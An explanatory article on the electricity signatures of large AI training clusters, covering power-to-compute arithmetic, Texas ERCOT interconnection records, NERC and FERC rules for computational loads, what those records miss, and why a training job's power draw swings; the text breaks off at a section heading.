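# Electricity and grid signatures of large AI training clusters

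## How much electricity a training cluster uses and who records it

A training cluster is a large group of specialized chips that work together on a single AI model. During training, the chips run the model over an enormous body of data and adjust its internal numbers after each batch of examples. For the most capable models, usually called frontier models, the job can occupy a hundred thousand chips for months. Every chip needs electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat, and removing the heat takes more electricity. The biggest clusters of late 2026 therefore rank among the largest single loads on the power system. (A load is anything that draws electricity, or the amount it draws.)

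Demand on this scale leaves traces because a developer has to ask a utility for a connection, the utility has to meter the electricity it delivers, and a developer who builds a private power plant usually needs a permit. A trace is a signature if an observer can infer from it that a cluster exists, how large it is, whose it is or what it is doing. Grid engineers want that information to keep the system stable, while AI governance researchers ask whether governments could use it to check each other's compliance with a future agreement on AI. Both groups rely on the same arithmetic relating chips, power and computation.

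### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and the two sizes of a site

A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity use, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount a 1 MW load uses in an hour. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, and a gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a thousand megawatt-hours. Dividing energy by time gives average power. Seattle uses around 9 million MWh a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and dividing that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average of about 1 GW. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that keeps the most detailed public database of AI data centers, and many of the figures below come from it.

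A site's power can be measured as IT power, which is what the computing equipment uses, or as facility power, which also includes cooling, lighting and losses in the power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's energy divided by the IT equipment's energy over some period. For capacity, Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a "peak PUE", the ratio of maximum facility power to maximum IT power. Its default is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. A site with 140 MW of facility capacity has about 117 MW for computing at a peak PUE of 1.2 and 100 MW at 1.4.

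Clusters also draw less than their rated capacity, partly because servers rarely reach the figure on their data sheets. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) measured a server with eight NVIDIA H100 chips while it trained image classifiers and a language model. The manufacturer rates that server at 10.2 kilowatts (kW), but it peaked at about 8.4 kW, even with the chips close to fully busy. Average draw is lower still. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) compared training workloads from two facilities and found a highest average of 7.79 kW, or 76% of the rating. The models in these tests were small by frontier standards, so the exact percentage may not apply to a run on thousands of servers.

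Cooling equipment is sized for the hottest day of the year, so it runs somewhat below capacity on other days. Chips also sit idle during maintenance or when they have no work to run. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption across the sites in its database is 60–80% of capacity.

### From chips to megawatts

When the number of chips is known, Epoch's formula for IT power is

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

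"Server power per chip" is each chip's share of its server's total power, including the power used by ordinary processors, memory and networking. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but its share of a 10.2 kW server is 1,275 watts, so counting only the chips would miss almost half the server's load. The factor 1.14 covers IT equipment outside the AI servers.

For 100,000 H100s, the formula gives 145 MW of IT power at full rating. Multiplying by a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 gives a facility capacity of 174 to 203 MW, roughly what a developer would want from a utility if every part ran at full power at once. Using the measured average of 7.79 kW per server instead gives 111 MW of IT power, or 133 MW for the facility at a PUE of 1.2. *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists a similar figure of 1.37 kW per chip, including the host processor, network cards and a share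 of cooling, or 137 MW for the cluster. About 130 MW is a fair working figure for what such a cluster draws while it trains. Since 111 MW, 130 MW and 200 MW can all correctly describe the same 100,000 chips, a power figure is hard to use unless it specifies whether it covers IT equipment or the whole facility, and whether it is an average or a maximum.

Anyone who knows the type of chip can also estimate the number of chips from a cluster's power. SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, gives both figures for one cluster. As quoted in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, it lists 110,000 "GB300 processors" with 220 MW of "compute power", or 2 kW per processor. "Processor" could mean one chip or two, because NVIDIA also sells these chips in packages of two. If each processor were a pair, each chip and its share of the server would have only 1 kW, less than the 1.4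 kW rating of the chip alone. The 110,000 processors must therefore be single chips.

### From megawatts to training compute

AI researchers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications of decimal numbers). The estimate is a product of four terms:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

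Utilization is the fraction of the chips' theoretical peak computing speed that the job achieves. It is well below 1 because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other.

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second (9.89 × 10^14) in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds. At 40% utilization, 100,000 chips therefore perform

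100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations.

A cluster drawing a steady 130 MW over the same 90 days uses about 280 GWh, which is what Seattle uses in eleven or twelve days.

NVIDIA's newer GB300 uses more power than an H100 but performs more operations per second per watt. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives figures of 2,500 trillion BF16 operations per second and 2.12 kW all-in for the GB300.

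| | 100,000 H100 | 100,000 GB300 | GB300s that fit in 130 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 100,000 | about 61,000 |
| Power | 130 MW | 212 MW | 130 MW |
| Energy over 90 days | 280 GWh | 460 GWh | 280 GWh |
| Operations at 40% utilization | 3.1 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^26 | 4.8 × 10^26 |

The same electricity supports about one and a half times as much training on the newer chip. Number format makes a larger difference, because both chips run twice as fast in FP8, an 8-bit format, than in BF16, and Epoch believes that most frontier training runs now use FP8. An observer who knows only that a cluster drew 130 MW for 90 days, and who correctly guesses 40% utilization, could therefore estimate anything from 3 × 10^26 operations (H100s in BF16) to about 9.5 × 10^26 (GB300s in FP8). Data sheets can also lead to overestimates. NVIDIA lists 360 quadrillion BF16 operations per second for a rack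 of 72 GB300s, or 5,000 trillion per chip, which is double the figure in the calculation above because it assumes "sparsity", a mode that skips half of the values. Epoch says frontier training generally doesn't use it.

A given amount of energy also does not correspond to a fixed amount of learning. When Latif and colleagues trained one image classifier with batches of 4,096 images instead of 512, the total training energy fell by a factor of four, with no change to the model's design. An electricity record can provide an upper limit on the computation a site performed, but much less information about how good the resulting model is.

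### The largest sites and runs in late 2026

At the end of November 2026, the largest AI data center Epoch AI knew of by IT power was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI (1,246 MW). The next largest were Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic (1,037 MW); Stargate Abilene in Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses (824 MW); Meta's Prometheus (676 MW); and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta (636 MW). According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

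These figures are capacities, while the figure for a city is often its average draw, so the usual comparison with cities is a little loose. At Epoch's default ratio of 1.4, Colossus 2 would have a facility capacity of about 1.7 GW. At 60–80% of that, it would draw 1.0 to 1.4 GW on average, as much as Seattle or somewhat more. San Diego averages about 800 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

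Heavy industry is a closer match. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) notes that semiconductor factories and aluminum smelters, which use electric current to separate the metal from its ore, can use several hundred megawatts and in rare cases approach 2.4 GW. Colossus 2 is bigger than most smelters but smaller than these extreme cases. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will be level with the extreme cases if it reaches its projected 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028. These industrial loads are steady, whereas a training job's draw can rise and fall within seconds because its chips compute and wait at the same times. Steel furnaces are the closest industrial comparison for these swings, and a reliability official in Texas has compared data centers to steel mills, citing their "very fast, very large ramps".

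As of September 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest training run with a reasonably firm public estimate, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is much smaller than the runs these sites could support. Epoch also estimates that the hardware had computing power equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, those chips would need 146 days in BF16 or 73 days in FP8, so the energy use of even a well-studied run is uncertain by a factor of two.

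Newer models have very probably gone past Grok 4, but the available figures are outsiders' estimates. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimated 1.3 × 10^27 operations for Anthropic's Mythos and a rival model, assuming 300 MW, three months, FP8 and 40% utilization. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* uses the same number, "probably" for Mythos 5. The commenter's estimate applies the formula above to assumed inputs, so it can't test the formula. At 300 MW, three months of training would use about 650 GWh.

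### From power plant to chip

Several parties handle electricity before it reaches a chip, and each keeps different records. The power plant's owner meters what the plant sends out, and the grid operator, which balances supply and demand across a region, collects those readings to run the system and settle payments. Grid operators and utilities also take measurements along the transmission lines, at substations or for whole regions, traditionally at intervals of minutes to hours, as Bashir and colleagues describe. At the point of interconnection, where the customer's equipment meets the utility's network, the utility's meter records cumulative use, again at coarse intervals, but does not show which devices are drawing the power or why. The utility also holds the customer's application to connect, called the interconnection request, parts of which can reach regulators and the public. Records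 on the customer's side of the meter are private. The site's operator can read the power draw of its buildings, racks and individual chips, but outsiders can't unless the operator shares the data. If the customer generates power on its own side of the meter, known as "behind the meter", that power never appears as demand on the grid. However, gas turbines need an air-quality permit, as do the diesel generators that nearly every data center keeps for backup, and local governments in the United States often put the permit files online.

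The most detailed records are therefore the least accessible. The public mostly sees documents about what a company plans to build, the utility sees how much electricity the site draws from the grid, and only the operator sees what the chips are doing.

### Four things an observer might want to know

Gigawatt sites are easy to find, and the companies usually announce them. Sites under 100 MW are hard to find and could together account for a lot of capacity, according to Epoch AI, which estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%). Electricity records might fill some of that gap, but an unexplained 200 MW load could be a data center, a bitcoin mine or a factory.

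Epoch estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so a site listed at 1,000 MW probably has between about 700 and 1,400 MW. Using several independent sources narrows the range. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch had six, including reports of power capacity and estimates from satellite images of cooling equipment, and they ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building. Figures can also go out of date quickly. Colossus 2 grew from an estimated 239 MW of IT power in October 2025 to 946 MW in June 2026, so a filing from the start of that period would have been badly out of date by the end.

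A permit or utility account may not show whose cluster it is, because the name on it may belong to a developer, a landlord or a subsidiary. Even when the owner is known, it may be unclear who uses the cluster, because AI companies rent much of their computing and the arrangement for a particular site is often secret. For Colossus 2, one of the better-documented cases, Epoch AI lists the owner, SpaceXAI, as a user alongside Anthropic and the software company Cursor.

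A cluster's capacity does not show whether it is training a model. If all of Colossus 2 worked on one job in FP8 at 40% utilization, it could repeat Grok 4's entire training run in about five days. A year of heavy electricity use there could therefore reflect dozens of training runs, one enormous run, or no large run and a great deal of inference (answering users' requests with finished models). The pattern of use over time is more promising evidence. Power use for inference tends to rise and fall smoothly with users' daily activity, while a training job starts on a schedule and its chips' power use then swings in unison. It is less clear whether this difference could still be detected if an operator tried to hide it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers this kind of monitoring against well-resourced states and describes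 classifying chips' activity from power consumption as "likely difficult", though perhaps feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could learn what each known workload looks like.

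## What requests to connect reveal in Texas and under new federal rules

A developer's request for power is one of the earliest official traces of a new cluster. Texas is a good place to follow these requests because one organization, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), runs the grid for most of the state and has coordinated large-load requests since March 2022. ERCOT defines a large load as one or more facilities at a single site with a combined peak demand of at least 75 MW, which is enough for about 37,000 to 43,000 H100s at Epoch AI's ratios.

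### From request to energization

A developer applies to the company that owns the local transmission lines, such as Oncor or AEP, giving the site's peak demand and the date the developer wants power. Since December 2025, applications have also needed a Load Commissioning Plan, a schedule of the steps to full demand, according to ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025). The transmission company passes the request to ERCOT, which gives it a number. Anyone with access to the plan would know how fast the developer expects the site to grow. For a site like Colossus 2, which roughly quadrupled in eight months, the pace of growth matters as much as the final size.

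Engineers at the transmission company then simulate the grid with the new load added. They check whether any line would overload, in normal conditions or after a failure elsewhere, and whether the system would stay stable after a disturbance. For this they need a dynamic model from the developer, which describes mathematically how the site's demand responds to changes in voltage or frequency. The results also depend on what other developers plan to build nearby, and many requests are for 1 GW or more, so ERCOT gives the engineers a list of other projects to include. The developer may attend the meeting that sets the scope of the studies, but its staff must leave when confidential information comes up.

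Once ERCOT approves the studies, the developer has 180 days to sign the agreements, put up the money for new equipment and tell the transmission company to start building. If the developer misses that deadline, ERCOT can start to cancel the project. Before the site first takes power (energization), ERCOT adds the load to the network model its control room uses and checks that live measurements from the site are accurate. It then monitors whether the site's consumption stays within the agreed limits.

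In the summer of 2026, ERCOT switched to studying requests in groups, the first of which it calls Batch Zero. The old system handled requests one at a time and could not cope with the volume, according to *Large Load Development* by Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in the state. In *ERCOT Update*, ERCOT's chief executive, Vegas (2026), told state senators that each project in the batch would receive a yearly allocation of power for 2028 to 2032. Developers must post financial security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1 GW site. ERCOT also planned to ask a sample of them for evidence that their projects are real, such as equipment purchase orders, land and construction agreements, and agreements with end users. The end-user agreements would be especially useful to an outsider because they can link a landlord's building to the AI company that will use it.

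| Stage | What the transmission company or ERCOT receives | What ERCOT publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Peak demand, connection point, start date, growth schedule | The megawatts, within a total for projects with no studies yet |
| Study | Dynamic model, electrical details, study results | The megawatts, within a total for projects under review |
| Commitment | Signed agreements, security, in some cases proof of land, equipment and end users | The megawatts, within a total for projects with approved studies |
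| Energization | Live measurements, updated growth schedule | The megawatts, within totals for approved and operating loads |

Only the information in the right-hand column is public. ERCOT's monthly slides break the totals down by size, region, project type and transmission company, but the *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) groups together transmission companies with fewer than five customers to protect customer data. The slides are the only public record of the queue, according to lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, a website that turns them into a dataset.

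ERCOT keeps a list of individual projects. In April 2026 it set up a team to send periodic status reports on all of them through the transmission companies. *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (Billo, 2026) showed ERCOT's board a sample report with invented entries. Each row gives a project's number, transmission company, owner and megawatts. A government with legal access to the real version would learn the size and nominal owner of every large request in most of Texas.

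ERCOT's monthly report on requests to connect generators lists each one individually, so a developer who plans a grid-connected gas plant beside a data center may leave a public entry for the plant but none for the data center. Billo reported a marked rise since late 2025 in new generation that shares a site with a large load.

### What Senate Bill 6 added

In 2025, the Texas Legislature passed Senate Bill 6, which wrote the 75 MW threshold into state law and allowed the Public Utility Commission, which supervises ERCOT, to lower it. The law is mainly meant to reduce the risk that other customers will have to pay for lines a utility builds for a data center that never opens. Weil's *Senate Bill 6 Reforms Interconnection and Colocation Rules for Data Centers* (2025) quotes the aim of "minimizing the potential for stranded infrastructure costs". Most of the disclosures are therefore meant to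 show whether a project is serious.

An applicant has to put up $100,000 for the studies and disclose whether it controls the land, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*. It also has to disclose backup generators that could carry at least half of the site's demand. This disclosure helps an observer check the site's size, because the backup capacity has to bear some relation to the load it protects. The same generators usually appear in an air-quality permit.

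The applicant must also tell the utility whether it is pursuing a "substantially similar" request elsewhere that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. A Texas Legislature committee analysis describes this duty as covering requests for service in Texas. On that reading, a developer choosing between a site near Dallas and one in Ohio would have nothing to declare, even though it would build only one. The disclosure does not cover what the computers will do.

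### 474 gigawatts requested, about 4 in use

In June 2026 ERCOT was tracking requests to connect about 474 GW of large loads, roughly 90% of them data centers, according to Vegas. ERCOT's record demand is 85.5 GW, as ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026) reports, so the requests total more than five times that record.

Operating load is tiny by comparison, though its exact size depends on how ERCOT counts. ERCOT's broadest measure adds up the highest demand each site has ever reached, so a site that has since cut back still counts at its old maximum. This measure covers projects that have gone through ERCOT's process since 2022, and it stood at 5,302 MW in November 2025 and 5,728 MW in February 2026. Using each site's highest demand in February alone lowers the total to 3,998 MW, and the most that all the sites drew at the same moment that month was 3,846 MW.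 (ERCOT's slides date these last two figures to February 2025, evidently a mistake for 2026, since lli-radar gives a similar figure of 3,883 MW for March 2026.) All of these numbers include cryptocurrency mines and other large loads as well as AI data centers.

The broadest measure is 1.2% of the June queue. More than half of the queue is less than a year old, and many of the projects don't expect power until 2028 or later. The low percentage therefore doesn't show that the rest of the queue is fictitious, though there are better reasons to distrust the total.

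ERCOT's large load queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* of March 13, 2026 noted that cancellations had slightly reduced the queue. On March 26, Billo put it at 410 GW, up 178 GW since the end of 2025. In Lli-radar's dataset, 172 GW of that increase came in March. Building plans don't change that much in a few weeks. ERCOT was preparing to move to batch studies at the time, so developers probably rushed to submit their requests first.

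Another is how many projects stall when ERCOT asks for a study or a model. At the end of July, Vegas showed senators a preliminary sorting of the queue for Batch Zero. It excluded 315 projects, with a combined demand of 274 GW, because they had no qualifying study. Another 47 projects (20 GW) had a study but were excluded because their developers missed the July 10 deadline for submitting a dynamic model. About 205 GW remained eligible. Some of the excluded projects were simply new, so exclusion doesn't prove that a project is fake, but a developer with a site, a tenant and a construction schedule has strong reasons to meet such a deadline.

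Companies file duplicate requests because power is the scarcest input for a new data center and a place in the queue costs little compared with the building. If a company wants one 1 GW site and applies in three places, intending to keep whichever offers power first, the queue grows by 3 GW but operating load will grow by at most 1 GW. Speculative requests come from developers who have land but no tenant and hope that an approved connection will attract one. If two of these developers court the same AI company, its future cluster appears in the queue twice, under names that don't identify the company, even though neither developer filed a duplicate request.

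ERCOT forecast peak demand of about 368 GW in 2032, based partly on requests to connect to the grid. ABC13 Houston reports that ERCOT itself considers the forecast wrong because of premature data center requests. According to ERCOT (2026), under a state rule that took effect in March 2026, large loads will need a signed interconnection agreement that meets the new standards to count in forecasts after this year.

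The later stages are much better evidence, though they still overstate what is running. By February 2026 ERCOT had approved 8,876 MW for energization, more than twice the 3,998 MW it observed that month. In late May Billo expected about 3.9 GW more to energize in the last quarter of 2026, roughly as much as was already operating. Those few gigawatts are a better basis than the 474 GW for estimating how much computing Texas will have in a year.

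### Who is behind a request

Officials who see the owner's name on a request may still not recognize it. Technology companies often buy land and negotiate for power through subsidiaries with unrelated names, give the project a code name and ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. Google used the name Sharka LLC when planning its data center in Midlothian, Texas, and the Washington Post reported in 2019 that local officials had agreed to keep the company's identity secret. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy asked regulators in 2024 to approve new gas plants for a customer it identified as Laidley LLC, which is a subsidiary of Meta. Both companies later announced the projects. Such secrecy tends only to delay identification, but the delay covers the months when a power request may be the only trace of a cluster.

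On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers in ERCOT's queue. *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT* (Bavto, 2026) lists what applicants have to disclose, including who controls them, how much electricity and water they will use, and what generation they will have on site. Patel (2026) reports in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that projects that don't disclose their ownership could lose access to the grid. The governor's need to ask for this information suggests that existing records did not reliably provide it.

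Governor Abbott's letter also alleged that some data centers had failed to answer the commission's recent survey of their water and power use, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). The audit carries a serious penalty for ignoring it. It covers 250 to 300 projects with about 200 GW of future demand, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). ERCOT's accompanying survey goes to more than 400 data centers, according to Weber's *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). ERCOT expected to finish the audit in December 2026, and Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that the first group of projects could not move forward until the middle of that month.

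The audit could establish who owns a site without showing which company will rent it. ERCOT's request for end-user agreements would help identify the tenant, but it applies only to a sample of projects.

### NERC's alert of May 2026

Federal rules have traditionally placed duties on the companies that run the grid, not on their customers. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the bulk power system, the network of large power plants and high-voltage lines. In 2026 it focused on what it calls computational loads, after disturbances in which data centers in Virginia and cryptocurrency mines in Texas suddenly stopped drawing power from the grid.

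On May 4 it sent grid companies a Level 3 alert, the highest of its three levels. Among other things, NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) tells transmission planners to collect the following from each computational load:

- minimum and maximum demand by season, with a forecast if the site will grow;
- the shares of demand that come from IT equipment and from everything else, such as cooling;
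- the fastest rate at which demand will rise and fall, in megawatts per minute;
- details of on-site generation, including when the site will switch to it;
- what the facility is for, with AI training, inference, cryptocurrency mining and traditional computing as examples, and percentages if it has several uses.

If planners collected all of this, they would have most of what an outside observer has to guess. Knowing the IT share, they would not have to assume a ratio between IT power and facility power. The on-site generation entry would show when grid demand understates a site's total use. With the last item, planners would ask the operator directly about training, which ERCOT does not appear to do at any stage of its process.

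The ramp rate might also serve as a rough check on the declared use. A site running inference has little reason to change its demand by hundreds of megawatts in a minute, while a training job can do so in seconds. A drop of 100 MW in one second is equivalent to 6,000 MW per minute, far more than the site's entire load. However, megawatts per minute is a poor unit for swings that last a second or two, so the figure a planner receives could describe only how fast the site starts up and shuts down.

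NERC also wants planners to treat some changes at an existing site as grounds for a new study. These include growth, new equipment settings and "repurposing" for a significantly different application. NERC's example of repurposing is a data warehouse or cryptocurrency mine that becomes an AI training facility. ERCOT's examples of a material change include a switch from a data center to a hydrogen plant, or a different mix of motors and electronics. Converting a mine into a training cluster might involve neither, because both sites mainly run computers. ERCOT also lists changes to control systems that affect how a site responds to the grid, which could cover such a conversion if someone reports it.

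Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and report their progress by August 3, but the actions in it are not binding, and NERC states that grid companies face no penalty for not taking them. AI companies did not have to respond. Little of the data that planners collect will reach the public, because NERC gives federal regulators an anonymized summary and protects confidential information in any public report.

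### A federal register of computational loads

NERC's next step is to bring the operators of data centers under its rules directly. In a presentation to an ERCOT working group, NERC (2026) set out its draft criteria for registering a "computational load entity", which it had opened for public comment in April. A company would have to register if its site

- contributes to a connected load of at least 20 MW,
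- connects to the bulk power system at a single point at 60 kilovolts or more, and
- hosts at least 1 MW of computational load, meaning demand from IT equipment such as servers, storage and networking hardware.

The 1 MW test is meant to exclude factories and hospitals that have a server room. The 20 MW threshold is about a quarter of the Texas threshold, so the register would include many of the sites under 100 MW that Epoch AI finds hard to locate. NERC's authority covers the contiguous United States, including Texas.

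The draft defines the entity as either the end user or the company that hosts end users. A landlord could therefore be the registered party for a cluster that an AI company rents, and the register, like the Texas audit, would then not identify the AI company. The register might still be more public than anything ERCOT produces about its large loads. NERC already publishes the names and functions of the companies on its existing registry, though not a list of their facilities and megawatts.

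*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued on July 16, made NERC's timetable compulsory. NERC must file a first set of standards for computational loads by December 31, 2026, and a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027. FERC, which has to approve NERC's standards before they take effect, also expected the registration criteria by December 31. NERC had already intended to file by the end of the year, but FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines".

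Approved standards are enforceable, unlike the alert. NERC described the first one as a "bridge" standard covering modeling, coordination with grid operators, and protection and control systems. Modeling matters most here because planners need to know whether a facility trains AI models, as the alert asks, to model its demand, which behaves differently during training. If a binding standard includes that question, operators of large clusters in the United States would be legally required to tell a grid company whether they train AI models. If it doesn't, they would still have to describe how their demand behaves, and a planner could draw conclusions from that.

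### Reporting energy use after a site opens

A request to connect describes how much power a developer expects to use. The European Union has gone further than the United States in collecting data on how much data centers actually use. A 2024 EU regulation requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report to a European database every year. At the 2 kilowatts per processor in SpaceX's filing, 500 kilowatts would run about 250 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, so the threshold covers practically any site that matters for AI. Because the threshold is based on computing equipment rather than a grid connection, sites with their own power plants have to report too.

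Operators report their installed IT power and annual energy use, among other figures. An observer would need both numbers to estimate an upper limit on a site's computation in a year. But the EU publishes only national and EU-wide totals and keeps the figures for individual data centers confidential.

An earlier attempt to collect similar data in the United States failed. In early 2024, the Energy Information Administration, the federal agency for energy statistics, used an emergency procedure to order cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. Miners sued in Texas, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. The lawsuit shows that operators of large computing sites will fight to keep their electricity data private, but a survey of data centers might still hold up in court, because the dispute was largely about the rushed procedure.

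### What the records miss

A large training run could fit below the 75 MW threshold in Texas. At SemiAnalysis' figure of 2.12 kW per chip, a site just under the threshold could run about 35,000 GB300s. At 40% utilization in the FP8 number format, these would perform about 5.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, slightly more than Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. A run of 1.3 × 10^27 operations, the size that outsiders have guessed for newer models, would take the same site about seven months. At NERC's 20 MW threshold, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about ten months. The thresholds suit their purpose of finding loads that could disturb the grid. A government that wanted to use them to track training compute would have to lower them every time chips improved.

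ERCOT's process now covers fewer small sites. Before December 2025, it applied to new loads of 20 MW or more if they shared a site with a power plant, but the new rules set the threshold at 75 MW for all sites. The rules also introduced modeling standards for loads of 25 MW or more, so mid-sized sites should still leave a technical record, but without the full sequence of requests and approvals.

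Existing connections are a larger gap. ERCOT's process covers new large loads, increases of 75 MW or more at an existing site, and existing large loads that add or move a connection point. A factory or cryptocurrency mine with a 200 MW connection could replace its equipment with AI chips without raising its peak demand, and its utility could keep billing the same meter. If the site keeps its owner and its connection, it may not need a new request. NERC's language on repurposing is meant for this case, but it depends on the operator reporting the change, and the planner currently has no duty to ask.

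An islanded site doesn't connect to the grid, so it falls outside ERCOT's request process. It would also fall outside NERC's register, because the draft criteria require a connection to the bulk power system. Among sites that do request a connection, speculative developers ask for more power than they will need, while a cluster that runs largely on its own turbines, as xAI's do around Memphis, can ask its utility for much less than it uses. An observer therefore needs to know what generation is on the site before treating the size of a request as an upper limit.

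An operator could also give false answers. A lie about size would be hard to keep up for long if the power comes from the grid, because ERCOT measures what the site draws, but nobody checks what the site is used for. The technical descriptions are unreliable even when operators don't intend to deceive. Billo told ERCOT's board that dynamic models for large loads "have proven to be inaccurate", and ERCOT is working with Texas A&M University on better ones. A planner who finds that a site behaves differently from its model would have good reason to suspect the model before suspecting the operator.

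An honest answer can also go out of date quickly. The same chips can train a model one week and serve users the next, without new cabling or paperwork. An operator that declares 70% inference and 30% training may be describing its plans accurately and still devote the whole site to a single training run for two months. An observer would have to look at second-to-second changes in the site's power draw to notice.

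## Why a training job's power draw rises and falls, and how it is smoothed

A training job's power draw swings within seconds because its chips switch between computing and waiting at the same time. The fullest public account of how this affects a site's demand is *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a study by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA. They used data from production jobs and were concerned that swings of this size can damage grid equipment.

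### One iteration

In most large jobs, the cluster holds many copies of the model, each spread over a group of chips, and each copy works on different examples from the same batch. The job repeats a cycle called an iteration:

1. In the forward pass, each copy runs its examples through the model's layers and compares the result with the correct answer. For a language model, that is the next word of the text.
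2. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers and calculates how a change in each of the model's internal numbers would affect the error. The results are called gradients.
3. The copies exchange their gradients over the cluster's network and average them.
4. Every copy makes the same adjustment, based on the average, and the next iteration begins.

Chips draw close to their maximum power during the forward and backward passes, which are dense arithmetic. Their draw falls during the gradient exchange because much of each chip is idle while data crosses the network. Each copy of the model needs the average of every copy's gradients before it can start the next forward pass, so chips that finish early wait for the slowest one, and then all of them start again together. Engineers shorten the wait by sending the first gradients while the backward pass is still running, but they rarely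 eliminate it.

*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded these phases ten times a second in 1,788 runs of fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. The forward pass appears as a short burst of high power, and the backward pass as a longer, more uneven stretch, since a typical layer needs one large multiplication going forward and two going back. The main runs used only four chips each, so the data don't show how a large cluster behaves.

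Other drops are slower. Computation largely stops whenever the job saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model that it can restart from after a failure. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports the power draw of one server with eight H100 chips while the Allen Institute for AI trained a language model with 7 billion parameters. The chips averaged over 600 watts each during training and just over 100 watts during each checkpoint. One run can contain thousands of these drops. The institute has since made its checkpoints faster, so the pattern may differ between developers. The paper also cites an early workaround for power swings, a setting called PYTORCH_NO_POWERPLANT_BLOWUP in PyTorch, a software library that many AI developers use.

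A failure can cut power more abruptly than a checkpoint, because one broken chip can stop the whole job without warning. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, examined a trace for a 40 MW cluster, derived from a job on H100s. The steepest drop followed a fault and reached 193.7 MW per second. At that rate, the cluster would lose 80% of its load in about a sixth of a second. The normal end of a job causes the same kind of drop unless something slows it, but the operator knows when it is coming.

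### A hundred thousand chips in step

Grid operators normally rely on what Bashir and colleagues call load diversity, which a training job lacks. During a heat wave, for example, air conditioners across a city work harder, but their compressors switch on and off at different moments, so their total power draw hardly changes from one second to the next.

Suppose that each of 100,000 chips alternates between a high and a low level of power 500 watts apart and spends half its time at each. If they all switch together, the site's draw swings by

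100,000 × 500 W = 50 MW.

If each chip switches at its own random times, most of the rises and falls cancel. The remaining fluctuation grows with the square root of the number of chips, which is about 316, so the typical swing is

√100,000 × 500 W ≈ 0.16 MW.

Synchrony makes the swing about 300 times larger, with no change in the number of chips or their average power. The swing also depends on how many separate jobs share a site. Four equal jobs with unrelated timing would typically produce a combined swing of 50/√4, or 25 MW, and a hundred small ones 5 MW.

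The 500-watt figure matches the drop that Morrison and colleagues measured at checkpoints. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) assumes a slightly larger drop, from 700 watts to 100 for an H100, and power supplies that lose a tenth of what they take in. That gives 667 watts per chip on the grid side, or 66.7 MW for 100,000 chips. The dip in an ordinary iteration may be much shallower. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, model power as falling by about 30% of its peak during the exchange of gradients, which would be around 20 MW for 100,000 H100s, counting the chips alone. So 50 MW is reasonable for a checkpoint or a failure, but possibly too high for the swing that repeats every iteration.

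### The measured trace and its spectrum

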